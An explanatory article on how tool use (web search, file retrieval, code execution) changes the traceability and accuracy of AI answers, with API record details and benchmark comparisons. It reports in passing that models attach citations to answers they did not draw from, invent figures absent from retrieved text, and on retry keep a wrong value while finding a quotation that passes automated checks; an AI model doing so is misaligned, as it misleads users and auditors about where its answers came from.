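# How web search, file retrieval and code execution change the provenance and reliability of AI answers

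## How an answer is produced with and without tools

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question from what it learned in training, or it can first use a tool to search the web, read a file the user has uploaded, or run a short program. The two kinds of answer often look much the same, but they differ in how often they are right and in what evidence a reader can use to check them. An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

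Take the question "By how much did this company's revenue grow last year?" It has a single right answer, and that answer goes out of date every year. Suppose the company is Tarn Valley Pumps, an invented maker of water pumps, and that someone asks in December 2026. The company's annual report for 2025 came out in March 2026 and contains these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
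|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 120 | 150 | 25% |
| Service contracts | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| Total revenue | 200 | 230 | 15% |

The right answer is 15%, a rise of 30 on a base of 200.

### Answering from memory

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard description, in which the model estimates $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. In training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. In the process, a great deal of factual information ends up in the parameters.

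A model answers from memory when it uses only its parameters and no tools. It predicts the figure after "revenue grew by" in the same way as the words around it, without looking anything up. If Tarn Valley's results appeared often enough in the training text, 15% will probably be the most likely continuation. Otherwise, some other percentage will be, and the sentence will read just as smoothly.

Models can recall company revenue quite well from memory, at least for companies that people write about. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested two models on 126 annual revenue figures from 19 companies that file with the US securities regulator. A Qwen model came within 5% of the true figure in about 49% of 252 attempts, and a DeepSeek model did so in about 84% of 630. Results were more uneven in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025),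 a much larger test of older models with 197,000 questions about more than 17,000 US-listed companies. Llama-3-70B came within 10% of the right revenue for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995. The models gave correct figures more often for larger companies, but they also gave wrong ones more often, because they were more likely to give a figure at all for a familiar company than for an obscure one.

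A model's memory also stops at a date. Developers could in principle keep training a model on new text, but *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's knowledge ends, reports that major updates are rare because retraining a large model is often impractical and new material can damage what the model has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Each release therefore has a knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026. Anthropic's equivalent page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists June 2026 and describes the cutoff as the date up to which the model's knowledge is fullest and most reliable.

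A model's published cutoff is a better guide to what it was trained on than to what it learned. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated US financial facts, using multiple-choice questions where guessing would score about 27%. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to the level of guessing for facts dated after mid-2021, although its developer's stated cutoff was December 2023.

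An answer from memory also comes with no record of its origin. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps over a vast number of documents, and ordinary training doesn't record which document a fact came from. Researchers have tried to add such a record. *Cite Pretrain* (2025), for instance, describes a method in which developers attach an identifier to each document during further training and then train the model to cite those identifiers. But this takes special training, and 72% of the approaches to attribution from memory in the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) only evaluate an unmodified model. Such a model can still write "according to the 2025 annual report", but it predicts those words just as it predicts the rest of the answer.

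Asking the model whether it remembers a fact does not fill the gap either. In the multiple-choice test, Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that counted toward its score, but chose an option marked as known for only 38% of facts. It was right on 61% of the facts it marked as unknown. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the exact figure, $55.51, as a guess.

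### The tool loop

Tools give the model text that its parameters may not hold. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide breaks the process into five steps, which look like this when the tool is a web search and the question is about Tarn Valley:

1. The application sends the model the question, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each one takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and supplies a query such as "Tarn Valley Pumps 2025 revenue".
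3. Other software reads the request and runs the search.
4. That software adds the results to the context, which is the text the model can read while it writes its answer.
5. The model either writes another call, which sends the process back to step 3, or writes its answer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model does not run anything itself. It produces a request, which the surrounding software may or may not carry out. For tools that a developer has built, such as a query to a company's own database, the developer's application runs the tool and returns the result. Anthropic's servers run web search and code execution, and they may repeat the cycle of request and result several times before the user sees a reply. The number of repetitions is limited, so a run can pause before the work is finished.

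Hallinan and colleagues write the model's continuation after a tool call as a sample from $P(s' \mid q, T, c, r)$, where $q$ is the question, $T$ the available tools, $c$ the call and $r$ the result. This is the same kind of prediction as before, with more text in the context. A search result that reads "revenue rose to $230 million from $200 million" makes the model far more likely to give the growth rate as 15%, but does not guarantee it. Information about the company stored in the model's parameters can still affect the answer.

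Both parts of this arrangement come from earlier research. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages of text for the model to use. In 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues and, separately, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published influential work on models that call tools as they write.

### One question answered four ways

**From memory**, the model answers immediately. The training data of a model with a cutoff of April 30, 2026 could include Tarn Valley's March report, though the model may not be able to recall a small company's results. The report came out too late for a model whose training ended in January 2026. That model may take "last year" to mean 2024 and report growth for the wrong year, and the wording of its answer would not reveal the error.

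**With a web search**, the model sends a query and receives a list of results, each with a title and a short extract called a snippet. It may open some of the pages or answer from the snippets alone. Suppose the top result is a trade-press story from October 2025 with the headline "Tarn Valley revenue up 18%". The story is accurate but covers a single quarter, so a model that uses the headline figure for the whole year will be wrong. The model may also not search at all. *LLMLagBench* points out that models with search can fail to recognize that a question depends on the date, and they can easily overlook the phrase "last year".

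**With the annual report uploaded**, the right figures are in the file, but they may not reach the model. Many systems split a long document into passages and pass on only the few that seem to match the question. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) put six questions, including one about year-over-year revenue growth, to 495 real annual reports, some of more than 700 pages. Across twenty models, answers to the six questions were right 77.9% of the time when the retrieved passages contained enough information and 12.0% of the time when they did not. The growth question could be hard. For the 2023 report of Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender, only two of the twenty models got revenue growth right, and six gave figures with no basis in the retrieved text. Spörer also found that both human annotators and models tend to mistake one division's figures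 for those of the whole company. At Tarn Valley, that mistake produces 25%, the growth of the pump business.

**When a model runs code on a spreadsheet**, it writes a short program, other software executes it, and the output is added to the model's context. If the spreadsheet lists monthly sales that total $200 million one year and $230 million the next, the program adds up each year and computes growth as (230 − 200) / 200 = 0.15, or 15%. The arithmetic will be exact, which is an advantage over having the model predict the digits of a sum. But the program may divide by the wrong year, which gives 30 / 230, or 13%. And if the sheet lists December's sales of $23 million twice in the second year, the program will compute revenue of $253 million and growth of 26.5% without any error message.

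### Provenance and reliability

Reliability is how often answers of a given kind are correct. One could measure it for annual-report answers by asking the growth question about several hundred companies and counting the correct answers, much as Spörer did. Provenance is where an individual answer's content came from and the steps the system took to reach it. For example, the 15% might have come from a table in the annual report, through one file search and a subtraction.

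Most of what anyone can learn about provenance comes from the trace, the record of a run. For Tarn Valley, it might include the search query, the pages the system opened, the passages or program output that came back, and the final text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, stresses that even a correct answer does not reveal which evidence it was based on. A trace helps identify that evidence, but it can show that the system opened a page without showing what the page contributed to the answer.

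A citation links a statement in the answer to a source. Suppose the model writes "Revenue grew by 15%" and cites page 41 of the annual report. Until someone checks the page, the citation is only a claim that the page supports the statement. If page 41, read by itself, shows that total revenue rose from $200 million to $230 million, it supports the statement. If page 41 is a letter from the chairman about workplace safety, it doesn't support the statement, even though the model cited it.

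Dependence is a separate relation. An answer depends on a piece of evidence if changing the evidence would have changed the answer. One test is to change 2025 revenue to $260 million throughout the report and ask again. An answer of 30% shows that the model was using the report. An answer of 15% suggests that the figure came from memory and that the model attached the citation to something it would have written anyway. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses a closely related distinction, counting a citation as correct if the passage backs the claim and as faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim.

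An answer can also depend on a source that does not support it. The model that read the October headline and answered 18% depended on that story, since a different headline would have led to a different number. But a story about one quarter does not support a claim about the full year. Wang and colleagues observe more generally that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

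A correct answer can have poor provenance. Suppose a model without tools replies, correctly, that Tarn Valley's revenue grew by 15%. The trace contains no tool call and there is no source to open, so the reader cannot tell whether the model produced 15% only because it is a common sort of number. To check the figure, the reader has to find the annual report and work it out again. A high score for that model on similar questions would be a reason to trust the answer, but it would not show where this figure came from.

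Now suppose that the model has the annual report, answers 25%, cites page 41 and quotes the line "Pumps 120 150". The page is real, the quotation is exact, and the arithmetic is correct. The answer has good provenance but is wrong because the line covers only one division of the company. A reader who opens page 41 can find the mistake in a minute, while a reader who got the correct answer from the model's memory could not check it from the answer alone.

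Errors of this type are common. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on extracting figures from US company filings. Each answer had to include the page and a verbatim quotation containing the number. A program checked that the page was among those supplied, that the quotation appeared on it and that the number appeared in the quotation. Of the 10,000 answers, 944 passed every check but gave a wrong value to a question that the pages could answer. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, such as thousands for millions. In another 30%, the model found the correct line but took the figure for the wrong period or column. Asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, one model quoted the right line but reported the third of its four figures, −2,874, instead of the fourth, 3,145.

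Nandula also let the models try again whenever an answer failed a check. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed did not fall for any of the ten models and rose significantly for four. In some retries, the model kept the wrong value and found a line in the filing that contained it.

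## What record each kind of answer leaves

Nandula could check 10,000 answers with a program because each one had to include a page number and a quotation. Most answers include less, and how much they include depends on which tool the model used, which company built it, and which settings the developer chose.

Developers reach the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The API returns a structured list of entries. One entry is the text of the answer, and the others can be used to build a trace.

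### Answers from memory

When a model answers from memory, the response contains little besides the text. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, lists one useful addition, log probabilities, which the API returns on request. They express the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote it. For "revenue grew by 15%", a developer might find that "15" had a probability of 0.41, "12" had 0.17 and "18" had 0.09. These probabilities would show that the model could easily have written something else, but not where 15 came from.

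Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but developers can't always read it. OpenAI offers an encrypted version, which a developer can send back so that the model can continue the conversation. Anthropic's *Messages* reference page describes a choice between "summarized" reasoning and none. If the developer chooses none, the response contains a signature in place of the reasoning text.

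Repeating the question is also an unreliable check. Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's choice of tokens by lowering a setting called temperature, but Anthropic warns that results vary somewhat even at zero. So if a second attempt gives 12%, that doesn't show that anyone misreported the first answer.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

A model's parameters hold no record of where a fact came from, so researchers have tried searching the training data. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 95 publications on the subject and noted that the largest developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can investigate only models whose parameters and data are both public.

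OLMo is one such model, and a tool called OLMoTrace compares its answers with its training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the procedure. The tool splits the answer into tokens. Starting from each token that begins a word, it looks for the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the training data. The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows. The tool then adjusts the ends of each run to avoid breaking words, and discards any run inside a longer one.

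The example is a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The tool found "Her career took off when she won the 1988" in the training data and, as a separate match, "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne". If a document had contained the whole sentence, the tool would have returned one longer match, so apparently none did. The claim that Dion won the 1988 contest is true, but neither match contains all of it.

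Short answers are even harder to trace. "Revenue grew by 15%" must appear many times in any large training set, mostly about other companies. *DebugLM* (2026) tested various methods on a similar problem, identifying the dataset behind a model's response. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scored 0% on a dataset with short outputs. DebugLM works much like *Cite Pretrain*, except that the model learns to report a tag for a whole dataset, which is far less specific than a page number.

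Other tools look for training documents that resemble the text in meaning. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface that converts the user's prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The interface then retrieves the closest documents from OLMo's training data and presents them as potential sources. But since the search starts from the prompt, it would return the same documents whether the model answered 15% or 18%.

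Tracing might be easier if developers built it into the model from the start, as *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes. Its design, PRISM, routes the model's predictions through "prototypes" that researchers can connect to training examples. Attribution to particular documents is still a goal for later work, and any system that attempts it will have to separate the influence of a specific source from that of boilerplate found in thousands of documents.

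With today's methods, a match shows that the training data contained some of the answer's wording or similar material, but not that the answer depended on it. For closed models like GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, only the developer has the data needed to look for a match.

### Web searches

A web search leaves a much fuller record. OpenAI adds an entry to the response for each action the model takes. A search entry usually includes the queries. Reasoning models can also open a page or look for text within a page. The answer includes citations, each with the address and title of a page and the citation's position in the text.

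The citations cover only part of what the model consulted, and OpenAI notes that the complete list of addresses is often longer. A developer has to request that list with a setting named `web_search_call.action.sources`. The list also shows when the model used a live data feed, under labels such as `oai-finance`.

Suppose the model consulted both Tarn Valley's annual report and the trade-press story about a single quarter, then answered 18% and cited the report. The citation alone would not explain the error, because 18% appears nowhere in the report. The complete list of pages consulted would include the story, which has the number in its headline. But the list contains the pages' addresses, not their text, so a developer could find the number only if the story were still online.

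By default, the response from Anthropic's *Web search tool* shows the query and, for each result, the address, the title and the date the site was last updated. It also contains the text of the results, encrypted, so the developer has a copy but cannot read it. To continue the conversation, the developer must send the encrypted text back unchanged. Anthropic's servers then decrypt it and restore it to the model's context, and they reject the request if anything is missing or altered.

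The readable part of the record is a quotation of up to 150 characters with each citation. That can be too short to support even a simple fact, as Anthropic's own example shows. Asked when Claude Shannon was born, the model answers April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The quotation gives the date but ends partway through a list of Shannon's occupations, before any birthplace, so readers have to open the page to check that he was born in Petoskey.

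A search that returns no results still leaves a record. The response contains an error code if the search failed, or an empty list if it ran properly but matched nothing. A developer who checks the response can therefore tell the two cases apart.

Anthropic's second web tool, the *Web fetch tool*, is easier to audit because its response contains the full readable text of the page at a given address and the time of retrieval. Citations are optional, and if the developer turns them on, they give the exact start and end of the cited passage within that text. Auditing is even simpler for developers who run their own search systems. Anthropic lets them supply results to the model as ordinary text, so they have a readable copy before the model does.

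### When the model filters its own search results

In a basic search with Anthropic's tool, every result goes into the model's context. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced dynamic filtering, in which the model writes a program to sort through the results and keep what looks relevant. Only the program's output enters the context. Filtering is on by default in the newer versions of the tool.

Filtering is useful because search results contain a lot of irrelevant text, which costs money to process and can make answers worse. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that filtering raised accuracy on BrowseComp, which asks for facts chosen to be hard to find online, from 33.3% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.3% to 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. On DeepsearchQA, where each question has many correct answers, the models gained 6.8 and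 7.5 points on a score that combines accuracy with completeness. Filtering also cut the text the models took in by 24%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gains are large.

When a model uses a program to filter search results, the trace is harder to interpret, because the model may never have read a page that appears in the results. Suppose a search for Tarn Valley returns both the annual report and the October story, and the model's program keeps only lines that contain the word "revenue" and a percent sign. The program drops the line "Total revenue 200 230" from the report's table because it has no percent sign, but keeps the headline "Tarn Valley revenue up 18%". Anyone who looked at the search results would see that the model had found the annual report, and might wonder why its answer was still wrong.

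To work out what happened, a developer would need the search results, the program and what it printed, which is the text the model went on to read. The developer may not be able to read that printed output. The reference documentation for Anthropic's Ruby library, which developers use to call the API, includes a result type for programs that handle web search results. In this type, the printed output is encrypted, but error messages are not.

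Developers can also set `response_inclusion` to "excluded", and Anthropic will then leave out the searches that a completed program made, along with their results. This suits applications that don't need the raw material, and it doesn't change what the model reads. But in the Tarn Valley case it would remove the only sign that the search had found the annual report. The default is to include everything. Developers can also turn filtering off by having the model call the search tool directly. The response then always contains the results, though their text remains encrypted.

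### Live links and saved copies

For most readers, the evidence behind a web answer is a link. The link leads to the current page, which may not match what the model read. Suppose the trade paper corrects its headline in January from 18% to 8%. A reader who then follows the citation will think the model misquoted the story, even though it copied the number correctly. Likewise, if a model misreads a page and the publisher later rewrites it, nobody can show from the link that the model made the mistake.

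Pages also disappear. Anthropic warns Claude users on its help page that links may occasionally not work. Hohensinner and colleagues describe the same problem with training data, where people edit sources over time and earlier versions can become inaccessible.

Even a reader who opens the link immediately may see something different, because the model may have used stored text that the publisher has since replaced. Anthropic's fetch tool stores copies of pages to save time, and may give the model a stored copy instead of the latest version. OpenAI lets developers turn off live web access, so that the search tool uses only material already in its cache or index.

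A saved copy is stronger evidence because it doesn't change. The best copy is the text that the tool returned to the model, stored with the time of retrieval. If a developer downloads the page a week later, the page may no longer match what the model received. Anthropic's encrypted search results preserve what the search returned, but only Anthropic can open them.

When there is no copy of a page, the reader can compare the date of the site's last update with the date of the model's search. If the update came later, the page may have changed. An earlier update is some reassurance that it hasn't, if the site reports its updates accurately.

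### Uploaded files

An uploaded file is less likely to be lost, because the user usually still has it. Establishing which parts of it the model read is harder.

OpenAI's *File search* tool finds passages in a collection of uploaded documents and passes them to the model, but by default it does not return them to the developer. In OpenAI's sample response, the entry for the search shows the query, but the results field is empty. The answer has four citations, all to the same PDF. Each gives the file's name, its ID and a number, which is 992 for two citations and 1176 for the other two. OpenAI's reference page defines this number as the file's place in a list of files, but the example has only one file, so the number looks more like a position in the text of the answer. It is not a page number, so a reader checking a long annual report would know which document to search but not where in it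 to look.

The developer can get the passages by requesting `file_search_call.results`. The response then includes each passage's text, the name of its source file, and a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant the search system judged it to be. This is one of the most useful records any of these tools can provide because it helps developers distinguish the model's mistakes from search failures, which they would fix in different ways. If the model answered 25% for Tarn Valley, the passages would show whether it received the line for total revenue and overlooked it, or the search returned only the line for pumps.

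The same information may be missing elsewhere in a provider's products. *Evals API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes one developer's attempt to view retrieved passages in the company's tool for testing models on sets of questions. The API, an exported file and the web dashboard all showed "File search results:" followed by nothing, whether the model had clearly received documents or had found none. This is a single report about one product, but it shows that a tool can have a field for retrieved passages without giving developers the passages.

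### Code

When a model runs code, the program shows exactly how it reached a number, as long as the developer keeps the program, its output and the data it used. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much of this they return.

OpenAI includes a program's output only if the developer asks for `code_interpreter_call.outputs`. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* returns it automatically. The response shows each command the model ran, its output, any error messages, and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. For Tarn Valley's spreadsheet, the printed output might be the two annual totals and the growth rate. A total of $253 million for 2025 would strongly suggest that the sheet contained December twice.

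The program runs in a container, an isolated virtual computer that also holds the uploaded data and any files the model creates. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* guide, a container expires after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then permanently discards its data, keeping only a snapshot of its metadata, so it advises developers to save anything they need on their own systems. If the model produced a chart of Tarn Valley's sales, the answer cites the chart by its file ID and container ID. Half an hour later, that citation may point to a file that no longer exists.

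Anthropic keeps containers for 30 days. It suspends a container after about five minutes without activity and restores it if the developer sends another request. But it automatically returns only files that the model saves to a designated output folder. If the model saves a cleaned-up version of the spreadsheet somewhere else, that file disappears with the container unless someone asks the model to copy it out in time.

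Anthropic also adds a signed label to images, video and audio that the model produces this way. The label names Anthropic as the issuer and includes a time. It also records that Claude provided the file and may have created or modified its contents. Anyone can verify the signature, but it covers only the file's origin, not the data or calculation behind a chart. Spreadsheets and PDFs don't get a label, and a screenshot of a labeled image doesn't keep it.

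### What users, developers and providers can see

People who use the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps see much less of this than developers do. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that answers based on a search may include citations, and that a Sources button, "when available", opens a list of cited pages and other relevant links. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (August 2026) reported that the button had sometimes moved into a three-dot menu.

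Users may also not realize what ChatGPT searched for. When it uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more queries, and it may draw on what it remembers about the user. In OpenAI's example, someone who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". A list of links would not show that the search had left out most of the city's restaurants.

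Claude shows an indicator while it searches. According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search*, the answer then comes with citations, links and, where appropriate, quotations. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, only some Gemini answers have a Sources button, and the links may lead to content "related to parts of Gemini's response". These links are weaker evidence of where an answer came from, because a page can be related to an answer without having contributed to it.

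Developers can see the entries in the API response and decide how much to show users. OpenAI requires them to show web citations as prominent, clickable links. A developer could meet this requirement without showing users the queries or the complete list of sources.

The provider can see the most, because it runs the searches and the code and can decrypt what it encrypted, but it may not keep everything. Both companies offer some customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and responses. Anthropic's basic web search is eligible, but dynamic filtering is not. Under zero data retention, the developer's own logs may be the only lasting record.

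An auditor who arrives months later therefore depends mostly on what the developer asked for and saved:

| Kind of answer | In the response by default | If the developer asks | What may be lost or impossible to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | The text of the answer | Token probabilities (OpenAI) | Which training documents the answer came from |
| Web search | OpenAI: actions taken and cited addresses. Anthropic: queries, result titles and addresses, short quotations and encrypted text | OpenAI: all addresses consulted. Anthropic: readable page text, if the model uses the fetch tool | The pages as they were when the model read them |
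| Uploaded file (OpenAI) | Queries and the names of cited files | Retrieved passages and their relevance scores | Which passages reached the model |
| Code | OpenAI: a record of the call and citations to generated files. Anthropic: commands, printed output and error messages | OpenAI: the program's output | Files left in the container, after 20 unused minutes (OpenAI) or 30 days (Anthropic) |

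## How much tools change accuracy

A fuller record doesn't make an answer more accurate. To find out whether a tool improves accuracy, researchers need to ask the same model the same questions with and without the tool. Many published figures only appear to make this comparison.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 factual questions, and it gets 600 right without search and 850 right with it. It would be natural to conclude that search corrected 250 answers and did no harm, but the totals don't show that. The researcher has to compare the two answers to each question:

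| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Wrong without search | 290 | 110 | 400 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Search corrected 290 answers and made 40 correct ones wrong. The net gain was 250, so the totals alone don't show the 40 questions on which the model did worse with search. The Tarn Valley question could be one of them. A model that would correctly answer 15% without search might answer 18% after finding the October headline.

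The totals do put a limit on the damage. Only 150 answers were wrong with search, so search can't have spoiled more than 150. If $r$ is the number of repaired answers and $s$ the number of spoiled ones, then

$$r - s = 850 - 600 = 250, \qquad 0 \le s \le 150.$$

Search could have repaired 250 answers and spoiled none, or repaired 400 and spoiled 150. Both would produce the same two scores.

In the table, search repaired 72.5% of the answers that were wrong from memory (290 of 400) and spoiled 6.7% of those that were right (40 of 600). These rates help explain why a tool can improve results on one set of questions and worsen them on another. If the model got 950 of 1,000 easier questions right from memory, search at the same rates would repair about 36 answers and spoil about 63, and accuracy would fall from 95% to about 92%. In practice the rates would differ between the two sets, but a tool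 can add little accuracy when the model already gets nearly all the answers right.

Some answers change from one run to the next even when the setting stays the same, so a careful researcher runs each setting several times. If 30 answers go from right to wrong between two runs without search, then most of the 40 that went from right to wrong when search was added may have changed for other reasons.

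Models can also decline to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports results on a set of questions across 41 topics, with no web access. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its score for right answers minus wrong ones was about the same. Search could have a similar effect. If search leads a model to give a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know", the number of right answers stays the same, but the user is worse off.

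### Figures from different questions

People often quote GPT-5's hallucination rate as 9.6% with browsing and 47% without. (A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.) The two figures come from different sets of questions, so the gap reflects the questions as well as the browsing and does not show that browsing removed four-fifths of the errors.

Hallucination rates can vary widely with the choice of questions, even when the tools stay the same. The GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025, charts these rates with browsing turned off for three sets of prompts. One model's rate was 2.3% on LongFact-Concepts, 9.6% on LongFact-Objects and 37.7% on FActScore, a roughly sixteenfold difference between the lowest and highest.

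GPT-5's reasoning version had error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% on the same three sets without browsing. Measuring the effect of browsing would require comparing these with its rates on the same sets with browsing on. Even if browsing removed every error, the rate could fall by at most 3.7 percentage points, compared with the 37 points implied by the popular figures. Browsing might still help a great deal with other questions, since the model already made few errors on these.

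FACTS, a group of factuality tests that Google released in December 2025, invites the same mistake. Google DeepMind describes one part as testing what models can answer without external tools and another as testing how well they find information with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-generated summary for journalists, lists these scores:

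| Model | Memory questions | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

According to the summary, all the models do significantly better when they can search. That may well be true, but these scores can't establish it, because the two columns come from separate tests. Subtracting one column from the other would suggest that search adds 7 points to Gemini's score and 43 to Claude's. Claude's memory score is probably low partly because Claude models decline to answer more often than the others. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45% of the memory questions. GPT-5 declined 13% and answered 64.3% of the rest correctly.

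Comparisons within a column are safer. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions and 35% fewer on the memory questions. Its overall score of 68.8% averages these two parts with a test of answering from a supplied document and a test of describing images. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46.1% on the image test, so the overall score doesn't imply that it gets a third of ordinary factual questions wrong, with or without search.

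More recent reports don't always compare a model's accuracy with and without search either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is good evidence that Astra is more accurate on difficult questions, but it doesn't measure the effect of search.

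### Specialist questions

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a fair comparison. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. The tested model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups from another model playing the user, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims.

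To limit costs, the researchers scored 500 of the 950 conversations: 100 in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in programming. In the first three subjects, they took up to five claims from each answer, and an automated judge looked up and read the cited sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not back the claim. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead looked for software packages and functions that don't exist. If it found even one, the whole answer counted as a hallucination.

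Fan and colleagues tested two models with web search on and off. The table shows their hallucination rates, with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
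| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The improvement was largest in research and medicine, where the models had to report the contents of particular documents. The only two increases were small enough that either could be chance. Claude's rate on programming rose by about 20 answers out of 600, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose by less.

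These models date from late 2025, and both companies have since released much stronger ones. The rates are also specific to a difficult test. Fan and colleagues designed its questions to stay hard even with search, and asked about obscure material that rarely appears in training data. Users with everyday questions should expect far fewer errors.

HalluHard's scores also reflect citation quality as well as accuracy, because the judge counts a true statement as a hallucination if the model cites a nonexistent paper for it. A model without search has to produce references from memory, which puts it at a disadvantage even when its claims are true. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Some of the overall improvement therefore comes from better citations, and the scores don't show how many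 more of the claims were true.

The models were better at finding a real source than at reporting what it said. With search on, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's research claims still included content that the judge could not match to the source, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. On a sample of about 120 research claims, the judge's content judgments matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, while two humans agreed 92.5% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift the scores by several points, but they are unlikely to account for a fall from 84% to 30%.

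The results can't show which answers search corrected and which it made wrong, because only the opening question is the same with and without search. Each follow-up depends on the model's previous answer, so the two conversations soon diverge. Mistakes can also recur within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. If search prevents an early mistake, it may prevent several later ones too.

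Newer results come from Anthropic's reports on its Claude models, which give some scores with and without tools. One test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists. Notes on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. A reader's list of results from the June 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5 gives 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. These gains of 7.9 and 5.5 points are modest, but the exam's creators chose questions that a quick internet search would not answer.

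If an exam has been published, a model with web access might find the answers online, and its higher score with tools might only reflect that leak. To prevent this in its September tests, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another Claude model read the records of the runs, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had evidently taken it from such a site.

The September report has two more matched results. Mythos 5.1 attempted 49 research-level mathematics problems four times each, both with and without tools. It got 179 of 196 attempts right (91.33%) without tools and 184 (93.88%) with them. A net gain of five attempts is too small to show much about the tools' effect, and the problems may have overlapped with the model's training data.

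On Chartography, a test of reading values from 100 specialized charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could run programs on the image and crop it. Claude Opus 5 rose from 29.6% to 83.0%, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 13 points to about 3. The tools helped the models examine an image they already had, so the result is evidence for computation and closer inspection, not for web search.

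### Recent news

Search should help most with questions about events after a model's knowledge cutoff. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI tested models on such questions every day from February 9 to 22, 2026. They used BBC News reports to produce 25 multiple-choice questions a day in each of six languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five options, and the right one was a specific detail such as a number, place or quotation.

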